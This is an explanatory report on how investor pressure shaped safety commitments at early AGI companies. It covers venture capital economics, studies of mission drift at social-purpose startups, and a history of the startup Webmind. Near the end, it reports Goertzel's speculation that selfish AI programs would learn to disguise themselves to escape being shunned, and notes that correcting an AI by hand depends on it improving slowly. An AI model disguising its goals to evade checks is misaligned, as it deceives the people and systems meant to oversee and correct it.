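# How investor pressure shaped safety commitments at early AGI companies

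## How are AGI companies paid for, and what do investors get in return?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can do. Since the late 1990s, when founders tended to call the goal "real AI", a small number of private companies have set out to build it. Nearly all needed other people's money for years before they had anything to sell. Some of their founders believed the technology could do great harm, and promised to limit how they would build, control or release it. Their funders had their own aims, and whether those aims weakened the promises depends largely on what each kind of funder gets in return and how soon it wants that return.

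Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems against it with the same test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, the first because human cognition is not really general and the second because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, OpenAI promised that commercial licences for AGI would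 benefit its nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not its investors. A dispute over whether a system counts as AGI could therefore become a dispute over whether investors profit from licensing it.

### What the companies promised

A safety commitment is a stated promise, enforceable or not, to limit how a company builds, uses, controls or releases AI because the AI could do harm.

Some commitments determine who controls the company. OpenAI placed a nonprofit board above its profit-making arm, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, set up a trust with the power to elect most of its directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes these arrangements as odd because both firms raise billions from people who want a profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up. A milder commitment would be a safety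 committee of the board, which the law professors Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require of AI startups.

Commitments on use rule out certain customers or applications. For instance, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders wanted their technology kept out of military work.

Publication commitments cover papers, code and model weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces). In its 2015 founding certificate, OpenAI states that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the words "when applicable" leave it much discretion. These commitments are hard to interpret because safety can be a reason either to publish or to withhold. A lab may promise openness so that no single firm owns the technology, or promise to withhold something dangerous. Investors usually have a commercial reason to prefer secrecy, so a lab that stops publishing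 may be yielding to them, acting on a real safety concern, or both.

### Patient money and its limits

Founders often pay first, from savings or with help from family, and this money brings few formal demands. Next come wealthy individuals, known as angel investors. They normally take shares and may want a say in the company, but they don't have to return the money to anyone by a fixed date, so an angel who believes in AGI can wait for as long as that belief lasts. Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, notes that both sources usually provide far less than a growing firm needs, and that banks generally refuse to lend to companies so likely to default.

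Donors can be even more patient, since they expect no return. OpenAI began as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. Donors get no shares and have little legal power to hold a nonprofit to its cause. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, they cannot sue to enforce the directors' duties, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can. A large donor's influence comes mainly from being able to withhold future donations.

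Under a government contract, an agency buys a specified piece of work, such as a study or a prototype, to be delivered by an agreed date. The agency normally takes no shares and gains nothing from a sale of the company, so it adds no pressure to grow. But it decides what the researchers work on during the contract, and a defence agency may want applications that a commitment restricting use would forbid. Its support lasts only as long as the contract and the budget behind it.

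### How a venture capital fund works

Venture capital (VC) comes from funds that buy shares in young companies and must sell them at a large profit. A takeover or stock-market listing that lets them sell is called an exit.

Fund managers, known as general partners, mostly invest money raised from limited partners: pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families. Limited partners typically put in $5 million to $50 million each, according to Aguirre, and get their returns as the fund sells its holdings. American funds commonly last at least ten years, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, although some well-established firms run "evergreen" funds with no fixed end. Extensions are common, and some estimates put the average life closer to twelve to fourteen years. A fund's term runs from its own start date, so a startup that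 takes money in the fund's fourth year has about six years left on a ten-year schedule.

The managers usually charge 2% of the fund each year and keep 20% of the profits ("2 and 20"). On a $100 million fund, the yearly fee is $2 million, however badly the investments do. If the managers turn the $100 million into $300 million, they also receive $40 million of the $200 million profit. Often they must first clear a minimum return, usually about 8%, before taking a share of the profits. They can therefore gain a great deal from a huge success while risking little if investments fail.

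A VC fund aims to triple its limited partners' money over ten years, a return of about 12% a year (1.12¹⁰ ≈ 3.1). It aims this high because limited partners could earn perhaps 7% or 8% a year from a stock index fund, with less risk and lower costs. Doubling their money over ten years would return only about 7% a year. Aguirre cites an estimate that some 95% of funds fall short of tripling it, but the target still determines which companies fund managers pick.

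Aguirre gives the example of a fund that invests $10 million in each of ten startups and ends up owning a fifth of each. Her figures leave out fees.

| What the ten companies sell for | The fund's 20% share | Multiple of the $100 million invested |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at $100 million | $200 million | 2.0 |
| Five at nothing, three at $150 million, one at $250 million, one at $700 million | $280 million | 2.8 |
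| The same, except that the best sells for $1 billion | $340 million | 3.4 |

A venture fund meets its target with five failures and one giant company, but not with ten respectable ones. Funds should expect failures, since Aguirre cites estimates that 75% to 90% of startups fail. He also cites an estimate that about 6% of a VC's investments produce around 60% of the returns.

Suppose a $100 million fund aims to return $300 million and owns 10% of a company when it is sold. If the company sells for $3 billion, the fund receives $300 million, its whole target. If the company sells for $50 million, the fund receives $5 million, a sixtieth of its target. Founders who still held a third of the shares would receive about $15 million from the smaller sale and might reasonably call it a success. But that sale would make little difference to the fund's returns, so its managers would often rather the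 company turn down the offer and try for the larger outcome.

VC investors can put pressure on a company in several ways. They normally buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of the founders' and employees' common shares when a company is sold or wound up. In the $50 million sale, a fund that had invested $10 million might have the right to take that money back first instead of receiving its $5 million share. VCs also negotiate for board seats and vetoes over major decisions, which usually give them more control than their shareholding alone would. Much of their influence doesn't depend on contract terms. They invest in stages, so the company must keep asking for more money, and other investors may hear about a founder who crosses one of them.

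Open-ended research fits the venture capital model badly because of how long it may take to pay off. VCs are used to long odds, and on paper, a small chance at something as valuable as AGI could make up for the losses in the rest of a portfolio. But the internal rate of return, a main measure by which funds judge themselves, falls sharply with delay: a tenfold gain is 900% a year if it takes one year, but about 26% a year if it takes ten. Nobody starting an AGI company could say in which decade it would pay off.

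Staged payment makes this worse because a company must raise more money before its cash runs out, and each new investor will ask what has changed since the last round. A firm with a product can show sales, and a drug company without one can show trial results. An AGI lab with no product has papers, demonstrations and the reputation of its staff, which are hard to price. It can build something to sell, but that takes researchers away from the original problem. It can also look for funders who do not need an exit, or sell itself to a larger company that wants the team. If it sells, the buyer inherits the lab's promises and decides how far to honor them.

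### Strategic investors and corporate parents

By the 2020s the leading labs needed more money than ordinary venture funds could provide. The median American VC fund of 2021 held about $50 million. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion over the following two years.

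AGI companies raised large sums largely from strategic investors, which are operating companies that invest for access to technology or customers as well as for profit. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined three such deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Public reports up to January 2025 put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. All three investors also rent out computing power, and much of their money was due to come back to them as payment for it. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had invested.

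The investors also got shares or rights to profits, a cut of revenue, and access to confidential technical and financial information. Their formal control was less consistent. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. But at least one developer had to give its investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud. The second term gives an investor a stake in the timing of releases, which a safety commitment might also try to govern, even though the term looks like ordinary commercial bargaining.

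A strategic investor has no fund to close, so it can wait longer than a VC. One of the cloud companies reasoned in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its AI partner defaulted. But how long an investor will wait depends on its own plans. Another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model became competitive. Meanwhile, an investor that supplies computing can have a lot of power over the AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

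A corporate parent owns the lab outright. It can fund research from the profits of its other businesses for as long as it likes, without planning to sell the lab, so it can probably wait longer for a return than any other commercial funder. In exchange, it can change the lab's budget, managers or research programme whenever its priorities change. The lab's founders keep only the rights they wrote into the sale agreement, and only if they can enforce them.

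### How money can reach a safety commitment

Investor pressure means any effect of funders on a company's choices, intended or not. It can reach a safety commitment by several routes:

- Through contract terms, an investor can obtain a veto, a licence or a claim on profits that conflicts with the commitment.
- Through shifted attention, the race for growth and an exit can take up the time and staff that a safety goal needs, even when, as Aguirre argues of social goals generally, no investor opposes it.
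- Through shortage of runway, a company close to running out of cash may accept terms, customers or a buyer that it would otherwise refuse.
- Through selection, funders decide which ventures get started at all, and may pass over founders whose promises look expensive.
- Through share ownership, staff come to profit from growth themselves and may side with investors against a cautious board, a danger that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ranks above pressure from traditional shareholders.

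Some of these routes leave much more evidence than others. A contract may become public in a lawsuit decades later, but a company that nobody funded leaves almost nothing to study. Investors' selection of which companies to fund could therefore matter more than the surviving documents suggest.

The main ventures, in order of founding, are these:

- 1997: Webmind, a New York startup first named Intelligenesis, which collapsed in 2001.
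- 2001 and 2005: Novamente and Numenta, two of the small companies that pursued general or brain-inspired AI after the dot-com crash.
- 2010: DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.
- 2010: Vicarious, a Californian company whose technology and staff went largely to Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2022.
- 2015: OpenAI, a nonprofit that added a profit-making arm in 2019.
- 2021: Anthropic.

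## What does research on venture-backed firms say about mission drift?

Mission drift, which economists also call amoral drift, is the gradual loss of a social goal as a firm pursues revenue or returns. Too few companies have tried to build AGI for their histories alone to show whether investors cause mission drift. But many ordinary startups have taken venture capital while promising to do some good, and researchers have studied what happened to those promises.

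Aguirre opens her study with Plum Organics, a baby food company that Neil Grimmer started in 2007 to improve what infants and toddlers eat. Plum raised millions of dollars, some of it from VCs that wanted companies with a social purpose, and gave away a package of food for each premium one it sold. It was certified as a B Corp, which requires meeting a demanding private standard for social impact. Campbell Soup bought Plum for $250 million in 2013, and Plum became a public benefit corporation (PBC) the same year. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A few years later Plum quietly gave up its B Corp certification, which companies rarely do, and in 2021 Campbell sold it at a loss.

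Aguirre argues that the damage in cases like this often starts when the startup takes venture capital, years before the sale, even though Campbell is the obvious culprit.

### What happened inside six startups

Aguirre spent over five years studying six firms, along with their investors and acquirers. All six had stated social goals from the start and had taken outside equity. She collected roughly 150 interviews, most of them at one company she calls Pantry Mate, and hundreds of documents, including pitch decks, financial statements and internal chat messages.

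Pantry Mate sells software to commercial kitchens. Its founders wanted to reduce food waste and make kitchen work less stressful. Aguirre began observing the company in December 2019, when it was just over a year old and its outcome was unknown. She had a desk in its offices for a month, then followed its meetings remotely until January 2025. During that time, the company raised over $14 million in its Series A (usually a startup's first large VC round) from a conventional VC firm and an impact investor, a fund that seeks both social and financial returns.

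After the Series A, Pantry Mate dropped a four-day working week after three months, even though staff reported it had greatly improved their well-being. A food-waste project lapsed when its state grant ended. The company demoted its head of sustainability and later laid her off. No investor had asked for these changes. The founders and the VCs had supported the four-day week, and the impact investor was unhappy enough about the layoff to demand a plan for making up the loss. Resistance to social projects came largely from managers and staff worried about growth. One employee said raising the money had left him "so panic stricken" because it would soon run out and the company had to concentrate on winning. About two years after investing, the impact investor worried that Pantry Mate no longer belonged in its portfolio because the company's social performance had weakened so much.

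A venture-backed startup has few staff and very ambitious growth targets, so it postpones work that doesn't help it grow. Aguirre calls this crowding out. The startup's leaders tell themselves they will return to the social goal when they have more resources. But each funding round raises the price the company must eventually sell for to satisfy its investors, so the growth targets rise too.

Pantry Mate's investors did have some influence, though. One VC recalled that when funding became scarce, the investors told the company to cut its costs by a set percentage so its cash would last longer. They let the founders choose the cuts, and the founders laid off a fifth of the staff, including the head of sustainability. Any company short of cash might have done the same, whoever had funded it.

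Aguirre picked Buffer, which makes tools for managing social media accounts, because it kept its social goals better than the other firms in the study. Its founder was careful in the Series A, raising only $3.5 million, selling about 6% of the company, giving the investors no board seat and choosing a lead investor with a stated interest in social goals. After Buffer became very profitable and chose to grow more slowly, the lead investor made it clear that the company was no longer a good fit for VC. The founder then spent $3.3 million, about half of Buffer's cash, to buy out nearly all of its VC investors. They made 40.5% over three and a half years, or about 10% a year. That is not far below a venture fund's overall target, but the buyout ruled out an enormous exit.

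Aguirre takes Buffer as evidence that contracts cannot protect a social goal from the VC model, but the case also suggests that contracts can sometimes help. The investors' small stake and the empty board seat let the founder refuse to speed up, and a clause he had negotiated in the original round let him buy the investors out. Few founders could copy him, since he needed both the clause and the profits to pay for the buyout.

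The other four firms fared worse. A fresh-food company had planned to use sales in rich neighbourhoods to subsidise sales in poor ones. After raising over $100 million in several rounds, it sold only in the rich neighbourhoods, and staff worked under the rule that "if it's not profitable, we can't do it". The founder of a cryptocurrency firm chose investors who cared only about money, hoping to learn from their financial expertise, and almost immediately reached a deadlock with them. The remaining two firms kept some of their social goals until larger companies bought them, but lost those goals soon afterwards. Three years after its Series A, one of these two firms was losing so much money that it had to sell or close.

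### Why sympathetic investors do not solve the problem

Aguirre gives three reasons why the impact investors in her study fell short as a solution, all concerning what those investors believed about social goals.

The investors assumed that a company's social impact grows in proportion to its sales. Pantry Mate's impact investor reasoned that selling ten units would do a tenth as much good as selling a hundred. But at the fresh-food company, sales grew because it had stopped serving the people it set out to help.

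The VCs also believed that social and financial goals rarely conflict. One said he had never seen the two in tension in a boardroom. Another could not name a trade-off in his fund's portfolio, although he had made Pantry Mate's founders explain how they would compensate for the social performance they had given up to save money.

Finally, they treated the social goal as a single quantity, when it was usually several goals that could conflict. Pantry Mate wanted to reduce waste and protect its workers, but its environmental projects gave those workers more to do.

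Because of these beliefs, impact investors saw no need to run their funds differently from other VCs. One fund did require its managers to give part of their profits to charity if the portfolio missed its social targets, but it hadn't set the targets in advance and would measure them only near the end of the fund's life.

Founders and investors often defended the cuts by saying that a bankrupt company has no impact. That is true, but Aguirre points out that it can justify almost any sacrifice. AGI companies are particularly susceptible to this argument if their founders believe that only the leading developers will influence how safe the technology is.

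Her study explains how crowding out can happen. She says explicitly that she did not set out to test how common it is, and six firms are too few to show that. All six took outside equity, so there is no comparison group of similar startups that grew without it. None of them went public. Estimating the effect of VC would require comparing startups that were alike before funding, where only some received it and for reasons unrelated to their social goals.

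### Other explanations of drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales blame takeovers for mission drift. Suppose a board runs a factory more cleanly than the law requires, at some cost to profit. A bidder willing to drop this policy can offer shareholders more than the current share price. A small shareholder may prefer the clean factory, but she knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she might as well accept the offer. Boards that see this coming may abandon the policy before any bid arrives. Aguirre writes that Hart and Zingales expect this pressure to have eased as companies adopted stronger takeover defences. They still expect some drift, because many directors believe, mistakenly in the economists' view, that they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares.

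The threat of a hostile takeover probably matters less for young AGI companies than for listed ones, because a bidder cannot easily buy a private startup whose founders and investors hold most of the shares. The belief about legal duty could affect either kind of company.

Management scholars put more weight on governance. Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair study hybrid organisations, which pursue a social mission while earning revenue and can lose sight of the mission while trying to earn it. They recommend boards that represent several stakeholder groups. Later studies that Aguirre cites found that boards with both social and financial representatives helped such organisations keep both aims. If governance is the main problem, a well-designed board should let a company take the same money with less drift.

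The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are more suspicious. They argue that some executives who profess concern for workers or society want more freedom from their shareholders, or hope to prevent regulation. In that case the company's mission hasn't drifted, because the company never meant to keep its promise once doing so became expensive. This explanation doesn't fit Pantry Mate well, since its founders hired a head of sustainability while the company was still small and kept looking for ways to preserve their social goals after the cuts. But Aguirre could see that only because she was there. Once a company has broken a promise, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was insincere or was crowded out.

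Aguirre thinks all these accounts start too late in a company's life, and she draws on two ideas from management research to explain why. Imprinting means that an organisation keeps features of the environment it began in long after that environment has changed. Path dependence means that early choices reinforce themselves until they are hard to reverse. A startup that promises rapid growth hires people who want rapid growth, pays them in shares that are worth little without an exit, and builds products for the customers who will grow fastest. Replacing the original investors ten years later would undo very little of this.

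Imprinting can also protect a social goal. A commitment that the founders build into the company before investors arrive may last for the same reasons. Aguirre argues that social goals are easiest to establish at the start. Two companies with the same investors could therefore turn out differently because one wrote down its promises before the first funding round and the other did so afterward.

### Evidence that investors will fund a stated mission

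*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) finds that VCs do not avoid companies that write social goals into their charters, which suggests that they don't see such goals as a threat to their returns. Chen and Mezzanotti listed every public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, from the creation of the legal form in 2013 to the end of 2024. They matched these companies, which numbered more than 6,000, and Delaware's ordinary corporations to a commercial database of VC deals.

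Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of public benefit corporations (PBCs) raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. This comparison overstates the advantage of starting out as a PBC because it includes companies that converted to the form later. When Chen and Mezzanotti exclude conversions and compare companies founded in the same year, the gap is 2.9 percentage points, or about half of the average rate. The gap is 2.1 points when they count only deals without an impact investor.

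Of the companies that both converted and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted during or after the quarter of their first VC investment. VCs can usually veto such a change, so they must at least have tolerated it, and some may have encouraged it.

Chen and Mezzanotti think VC firms back public benefit corporations (PBCs) mainly because of investors' own preferences. VC firms became about 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they had raised a fund whose aims included impact. But firms may launch such funds when they already plan to back PBCs, so the researchers looked for a change in preferences that the VCs had not chosen.

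By the end of 2024, 21 states had restricted their public investment funds from considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Public pension funds supply over 30% of the money that venture capital (VC) funds raise, so the restrictions should make social goals less attractive to VCs who depend on pension money. Chen and Mezzanotti compared changes in the share of startups that were public benefit corporations (PBCs) in these states with changes over the same period in states without a restriction. After the restrictions, the PBC share of VC deals fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other states, from an average of 1.2%. Among startups that filed to raise private capital, the share founded as PBCs also fell by 0.9 points, from an average of 1.4%.

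This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that funders' preferences affect which companies get started and how they describe themselves. The main estimate for VC deals is only weakly significant, although several variants are stronger. An anti-ESG policy may also coincide with a wider political shift that discourages founders from using the PBC label, whatever their investors think.

The results also do not contradict Aguirre's, because Chen and Mezzanotti study who receives money, while Aguirre studies what happens to a company afterwards. Chen and Mezzanotti find some evidence that PBCs file more green patents, but otherwise leave open whether PBCs deliver the benefits they promise. PBCs have to prove little by law, since Delaware requires a report to shareholders every two years but no public disclosure or outside check. Plum Organics drifted from its mission even though it was a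 PBC with socially minded investors.

Most of the money for public benefit corporations (PBCs) seems to come from conventional investors. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, traced 707 funding rounds in 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, totaling over $2.5 billion. They could identify the investors in about half of the rounds. Nine of the ten investors linked to the most funding were conventional profit-seekers, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

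Dorff and colleagues suspect that these investors cared little about PBC status. Promising startups are scarce, and a VC may accept an unusual charter to get a share of one, especially if the social goal costs little or appeals to customers. They also found that PBCs raised less per round, with an average of $7.2 million against $16.5 million for other companies backed by the same investors. The gap was widest in late-stage rounds, where the medians were $5 million and $21 million. Chen and Mezzanotti, however, report a slightly larger average deal for PBCs, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million. Their data run two years longer, and a few very large rounds can raise an average substantially, so it is unclear whether investors still invest less in PBCs when the sums are large, which matters more for AGI companies than whether a PBC can raise its first few million.

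### Ethics policies at AI startups

Surveys of AI startups are more relevant, although the policies they cover mostly concern privacy and biased data, not the danger of very capable AI. For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 AI startups in early 2021 and received 225 responses (6%). Of the startups that responded, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Startups were more likely to have principles if they had already raised money from institutional investors beyond the seed stage, shared data with large technology companies, or had been affected by privacy regulation.

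Adopting principles is easy, so it is more informative to ask whether a company has ever given anything up for them. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Start ups and AI ethics*, an Australian law firm's summary of the survey, 40% had never applied their policy in a way that required a sacrifice, such as discarding data, firing someone or refusing a sale. Bessen and colleagues found that such sacrifices were more common among startups that shared data with large technology companies and had experience of European privacy law. They do not list institutional funding among the associated factors. Investors may therefore encourage companies to write a policy without making them more likely to follow it.

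A larger survey, *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), complicates this. It drew 376 responses from 4,593 startups, a rate of 8%. Having an ethics policy was unrelated to raising more money, but startups that had taken costly action, such as dropping data or turning down business, tended to raise more VC afterwards. VCs may reward these actions or see them as signs of a well-run company. It is at least as likely that strong startups can afford to refuse a customer and would have raised more money anyway. Both surveys show only correlations, and founders who care about ethics were probably more willing to answer.

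### Predictions for the AGI companies

These accounts lead to different expectations about AGI companies, which their contracts, emails and histories can test:

- If crowding out is the main process, safety work should shrink after a company takes venture capital, without any investor asking for it. Staff should justify the cuts by pointing to the next round or to competitors. Safety research, which needs people and time, should suffer before a simple ban such as a refusal of military work. Companies with patient funders should keep more of their safety work, and if they lose just as much, the investors' timetable is probably not the cause.
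- If control matters most, commitments should survive funding rounds and fail after a sale or a change of board. They should last longer where someone whom neither the investors nor the buyer can remove has the power to enforce them.
- If the founders were never fully committed, their promises should give way the first time they become expensive, even when donors are paying the bills. A founder who accepts a lower price or turns down money to protect a promise is evidence against this.
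- If investors' preferences decide what gets built, companies that promise safety should find their early money among people who already worry about AGI. Their promises should come under strain when they need more than those people can supply, or when such investors lose interest.

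## What did investors want from Webmind, the AGI startup of the dot-com boom?

Webmind, originally called Intelligenesis, tried to build a thinking machine between 1997 and 2001, and sold simpler programs to pay for it. Ben Goertzel, who had taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities, designed the machine. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, was the first chief executive. They met online after Pazer read an article he had written about a "global brain" that would emerge from the world's computer networks. Goertzel thought that a program able to read and understand much of the internet could trigger this, and the company called that program the AI Engine.

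Most of the story comes from *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), by Webmind's founder, Goertzel. He wrote it a week after the company closed on April 2, 2001, while phoning possible backers for money to finish the machine, so he had reason to describe the machine as nearly done. He has also given differing accounts of his role in the business. In June 2001 he told prospective investors that he had never had a formal day-to-day role in Webmind's business matters, but he wrote on his later résumé that he managed marketing and sales and raised roughly $21 million for the company from private investors, sometimes in a supporting role.

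### Who paid, and why

Goertzel and Pazer looked for venture capital for some time and found none. In early 1998 Pazer's family put in enough seed money for about three months. Then Tom Petzinger, a columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote about the company, and wealthy readers sent enough to keep it running for about six more months. A few of these investors, including two psychologists who were friends of Goertzel's, understood what he was attempting. He thought most of them simply saw clever people doing something exciting during a boom.

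A loan from a friend kept the company running until its first VC deal closed in early 1999. The investor was a small Chicago firm, and one of its partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. More than once in this period, money reached the bank a couple of hours before the paychecks had to go out.

One of the Chicago partners raised more money by calling Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". In the partner's telling, investors would become incredibly rich if the founders built a thinking machine and predicted the markets, and if the founders failed, investors could at least tell people they had been in on an interesting swindle. The pitch left out the possibility that the machine would work and do harm.

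The Chicago firm was not especially impatient, though. It wanted to invest more and advised the founders to keep extra cash in the bank. The founders persuaded it to invest less because they expected revenue soon and thought they could easily raise more money. They were therefore partly responsible for Webmind's short runway.

In April 1999 Andy Siciliano became Webmind's chief executive and brought a substantial investment with him. He had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS until his group lost hundreds of millions of dollars in the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Goertzel and Pazer wanted him to start a fund that would trade on their software's predictions, but Siciliano preferred an internet business because internet founders were getting richer than bankers. He and his associates, including a major Asian financier, paid Webmind's bills for a long time.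 As both chief executive and main investor, Siciliano could influence the company without relying on contract terms.

The company grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. In the summer of 2000 it reached a deal with an overseas media company, which would make a strategic investment of several million dollars, build Webmind's software into its own systems and help sell the software in its home country. The two sides then negotiated for eight months over points Goertzel considered trivial, while Webmind pursued ordinary American VCs less eagerly than he later thought wise. According to Webmind's announcement of its likely bankruptcy, the investor pulled out while they were arranging the wire transfer.

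Goertzel never learned why the investor backed out, but he suspected that the slump in American technology companies was the reason. Webmind offered to concede every remaining point and even to change its business substantially, but the investor still refused. A company in that position would presumably have offered to drop a safety commitment too, if it had made one. Siciliano's circle put together one more funding round, but a major part of it fell through after news broke of a minor scandal involving one of the investors.

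### From the AI Engine to sorting documents

Goertzel had always planned to sell pieces of the unfinished engine. The first product, the Market Predictor, was Pazer's idea. As an analyst, she had watched one group of colleagues analyze numbers while another read the news, and she wanted software that did both. In an early trade report, Rogers repeats the company's claim that adding news to five trading models raised their profits by 300% to more than 1,100%. Pazer also told him that Intelligenesis had cancelled a knowledge-management product because nothing in that field was making money.

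The Market Predictor at first used the AI Engine to analyze text. The team then realized a much simpler program could do the same job, and built one. This made sense as engineering, but the company's main product no longer depended on its main research project.

Hardly anyone would buy the Predictor, even with Siciliano vouching for it, because too many frauds and self-deceived geniuses had already claimed to predict the markets. When Intelligenesis (1999) announced his appointment, it still presented finance as its first market and promised version 1.0 of Webmind by the end of the year. But the company was already experimenting with financial message boards, where it hoped to pick out the posts worth reading.

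Webmind first used the Market Predictor to choose texts for people to read. This worked badly, because posts that help forecast a share price, such as a hundred insults aimed at Microsoft, may not be worth reading. The team therefore wrote separate software that sorted texts into categories, and tried to sell it as NewsCruncher. When that didn't sell either, they turned it into the Classification System, a general tool for sorting documents that used some of the AI Engine's code but did not run on the engine. Webmind signed its first commercial partnership on June 7, 2000, more than three years after its founding, as Sherwood (2000) reported in *Artificial IQ*. The partner, NetCurrents, monitored what people were writing online about companies.

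Goertzel gave two explanations for the move away from finance. In his April essay, he wrote that the company needed something easier to sell than the Predictor and easier to finish than real AI. *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), his June pitch for his next company, added that investors valued financial funds at two times earnings and internet companies at "infinity times earnings". Both may be true. If the second is, Webmind chose its products partly to raise its valuation, which is investor pressure even if no investor asked for the change. Goertzel called the move a big mistake. When the internet boom ended, many of the dot-coms that had wanted Webmind's software could no longer buy anything.

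Webmind kept building the AI Engine until it ran out of money, even while it searched for revenue. At the project's peak, 50 scientists and engineers worked on the engine, and some of the staff who worked on other things resented how much time and money it consumed. Unlike Pantry Mate, which soon gave up its four-day week, Webmind kept its long-term project, probably because Goertzel was chairman and chief technology officer and had started the company to build the engine. He never let the products replace it, although they took some of his time and attention.

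### Would five years of funding have been enough?

Goertzel blamed Webmind's failure on bad luck, poor marketing and lack of time. He wrote that the company would have survived if the media company had not withdrawn. He also claimed that the Classification System was 98% accurate, compared with 40% to 60% for competing products, and that worse products with better marketing outsold it. Webmind's scientists spent weeks helping each customer use the software before the company realized that it should charge for this work.

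Above all, he wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. Chip companies sometimes get such funding because investors accept that a chip takes years to design. He argued that research on real AI involves so many dead ends that nobody can justify each step by what it adds to revenue. He thought he could have found the money in 1998 if he had known more about business.

This plausibly explains why the company failed, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the company had no thinking machine. The AI Engine consisted of many small programs, or agents, that handled different parts of thought and passed results to one another. General intelligence was supposed to emerge from their interaction. Early tests convinced the team that the system would need billions of agents. In 1999 the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch because the agents' growing complexity was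 straining the code. The system was also poor at learning language from text alone, so the team added rules that linguists had written by hand. The team then planned to teach the system as one teaches a child, in a simple simulated world of files and data streams.

All of Webmind's parts first ran together properly at the start of 2001. The system had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the only way to find good values was by experiment. But it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, which also ruled out most of the experiments, so nobody could find out whether the design would learn as Goertzel predicted.

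Five years of funding from early 1998 would have lasted until early 2003, past the company's mid-2002 target for finishing the engine. That target is hard to trust. Goertzel recalls thinking that the team was almost there in 1999, and again at the end of 2000. In April 2001 he called the machine three-quarters finished, but in June he said that a faster version, in the programming language C, was about one-third done. He also conceded that building the system in Java, which never ran fast enough, had been a mistake. More money would probably have let the team finish the rewrite and test the idea, but there is no evidence that the test would have succeeded.

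### What Webmind said about the danger

In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), published the month the company closed, Goertzel expected a first working version within 18 to 24 months of new funding. He expected the program to begin rewriting its own source code a couple of years later and grow exponentially more intelligent. It would run its heaviest computations on thousands or even millions of machines across the internet. The company had hoped that customers for its ordinary products would be the first to test the real AI.

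Webmind does not appear to have had a safety policy, so the evidence of its approach to safety comes from Goertzel's writing and his descriptions of staff discussions. In October 2000 a member of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, asked him about runaway AI. In a reply that Brian Atkins (2000) copied to another list, Goertzel said he had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil of its own accord, because it would grow up serving people rather than fighting off predators. He worried more about evil humans using AI.

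Goertzel attached part of a forthcoming book, which mentions long email threads among Webmind's staff about the morality of "Webminds", mixed in with bug reports and questions about Java. The book proposes to build in compassion by making each Webmind happier when those it deals with are happy. But Goertzel thought one selfish Webmind in a compassionate community would have an advantage, and others would copy it. A global authority could in theory admit only compassionate programs, but he thought this would never work, because nobody owns the internet. The compassionate Webminds would instead have to shun the selfish ones, which would then learn to disguise themselves. He had run some simulations that supported the value of compassion, but had not built a large network of Webminds.

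Atkins and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that aimed to make superhuman AI turn out well for humanity. In an October 2000 post, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel pictured a friendly AI becoming smarter slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least worth designing for. When Webmind closed, Goertzel still expected the rise to take a few years. The speed mattered for the design because Webmind's staff planned to adjust by hand what made the system happy as it matured, and they could do that only if it matured slowly enough for them to notice and correct mistakes.

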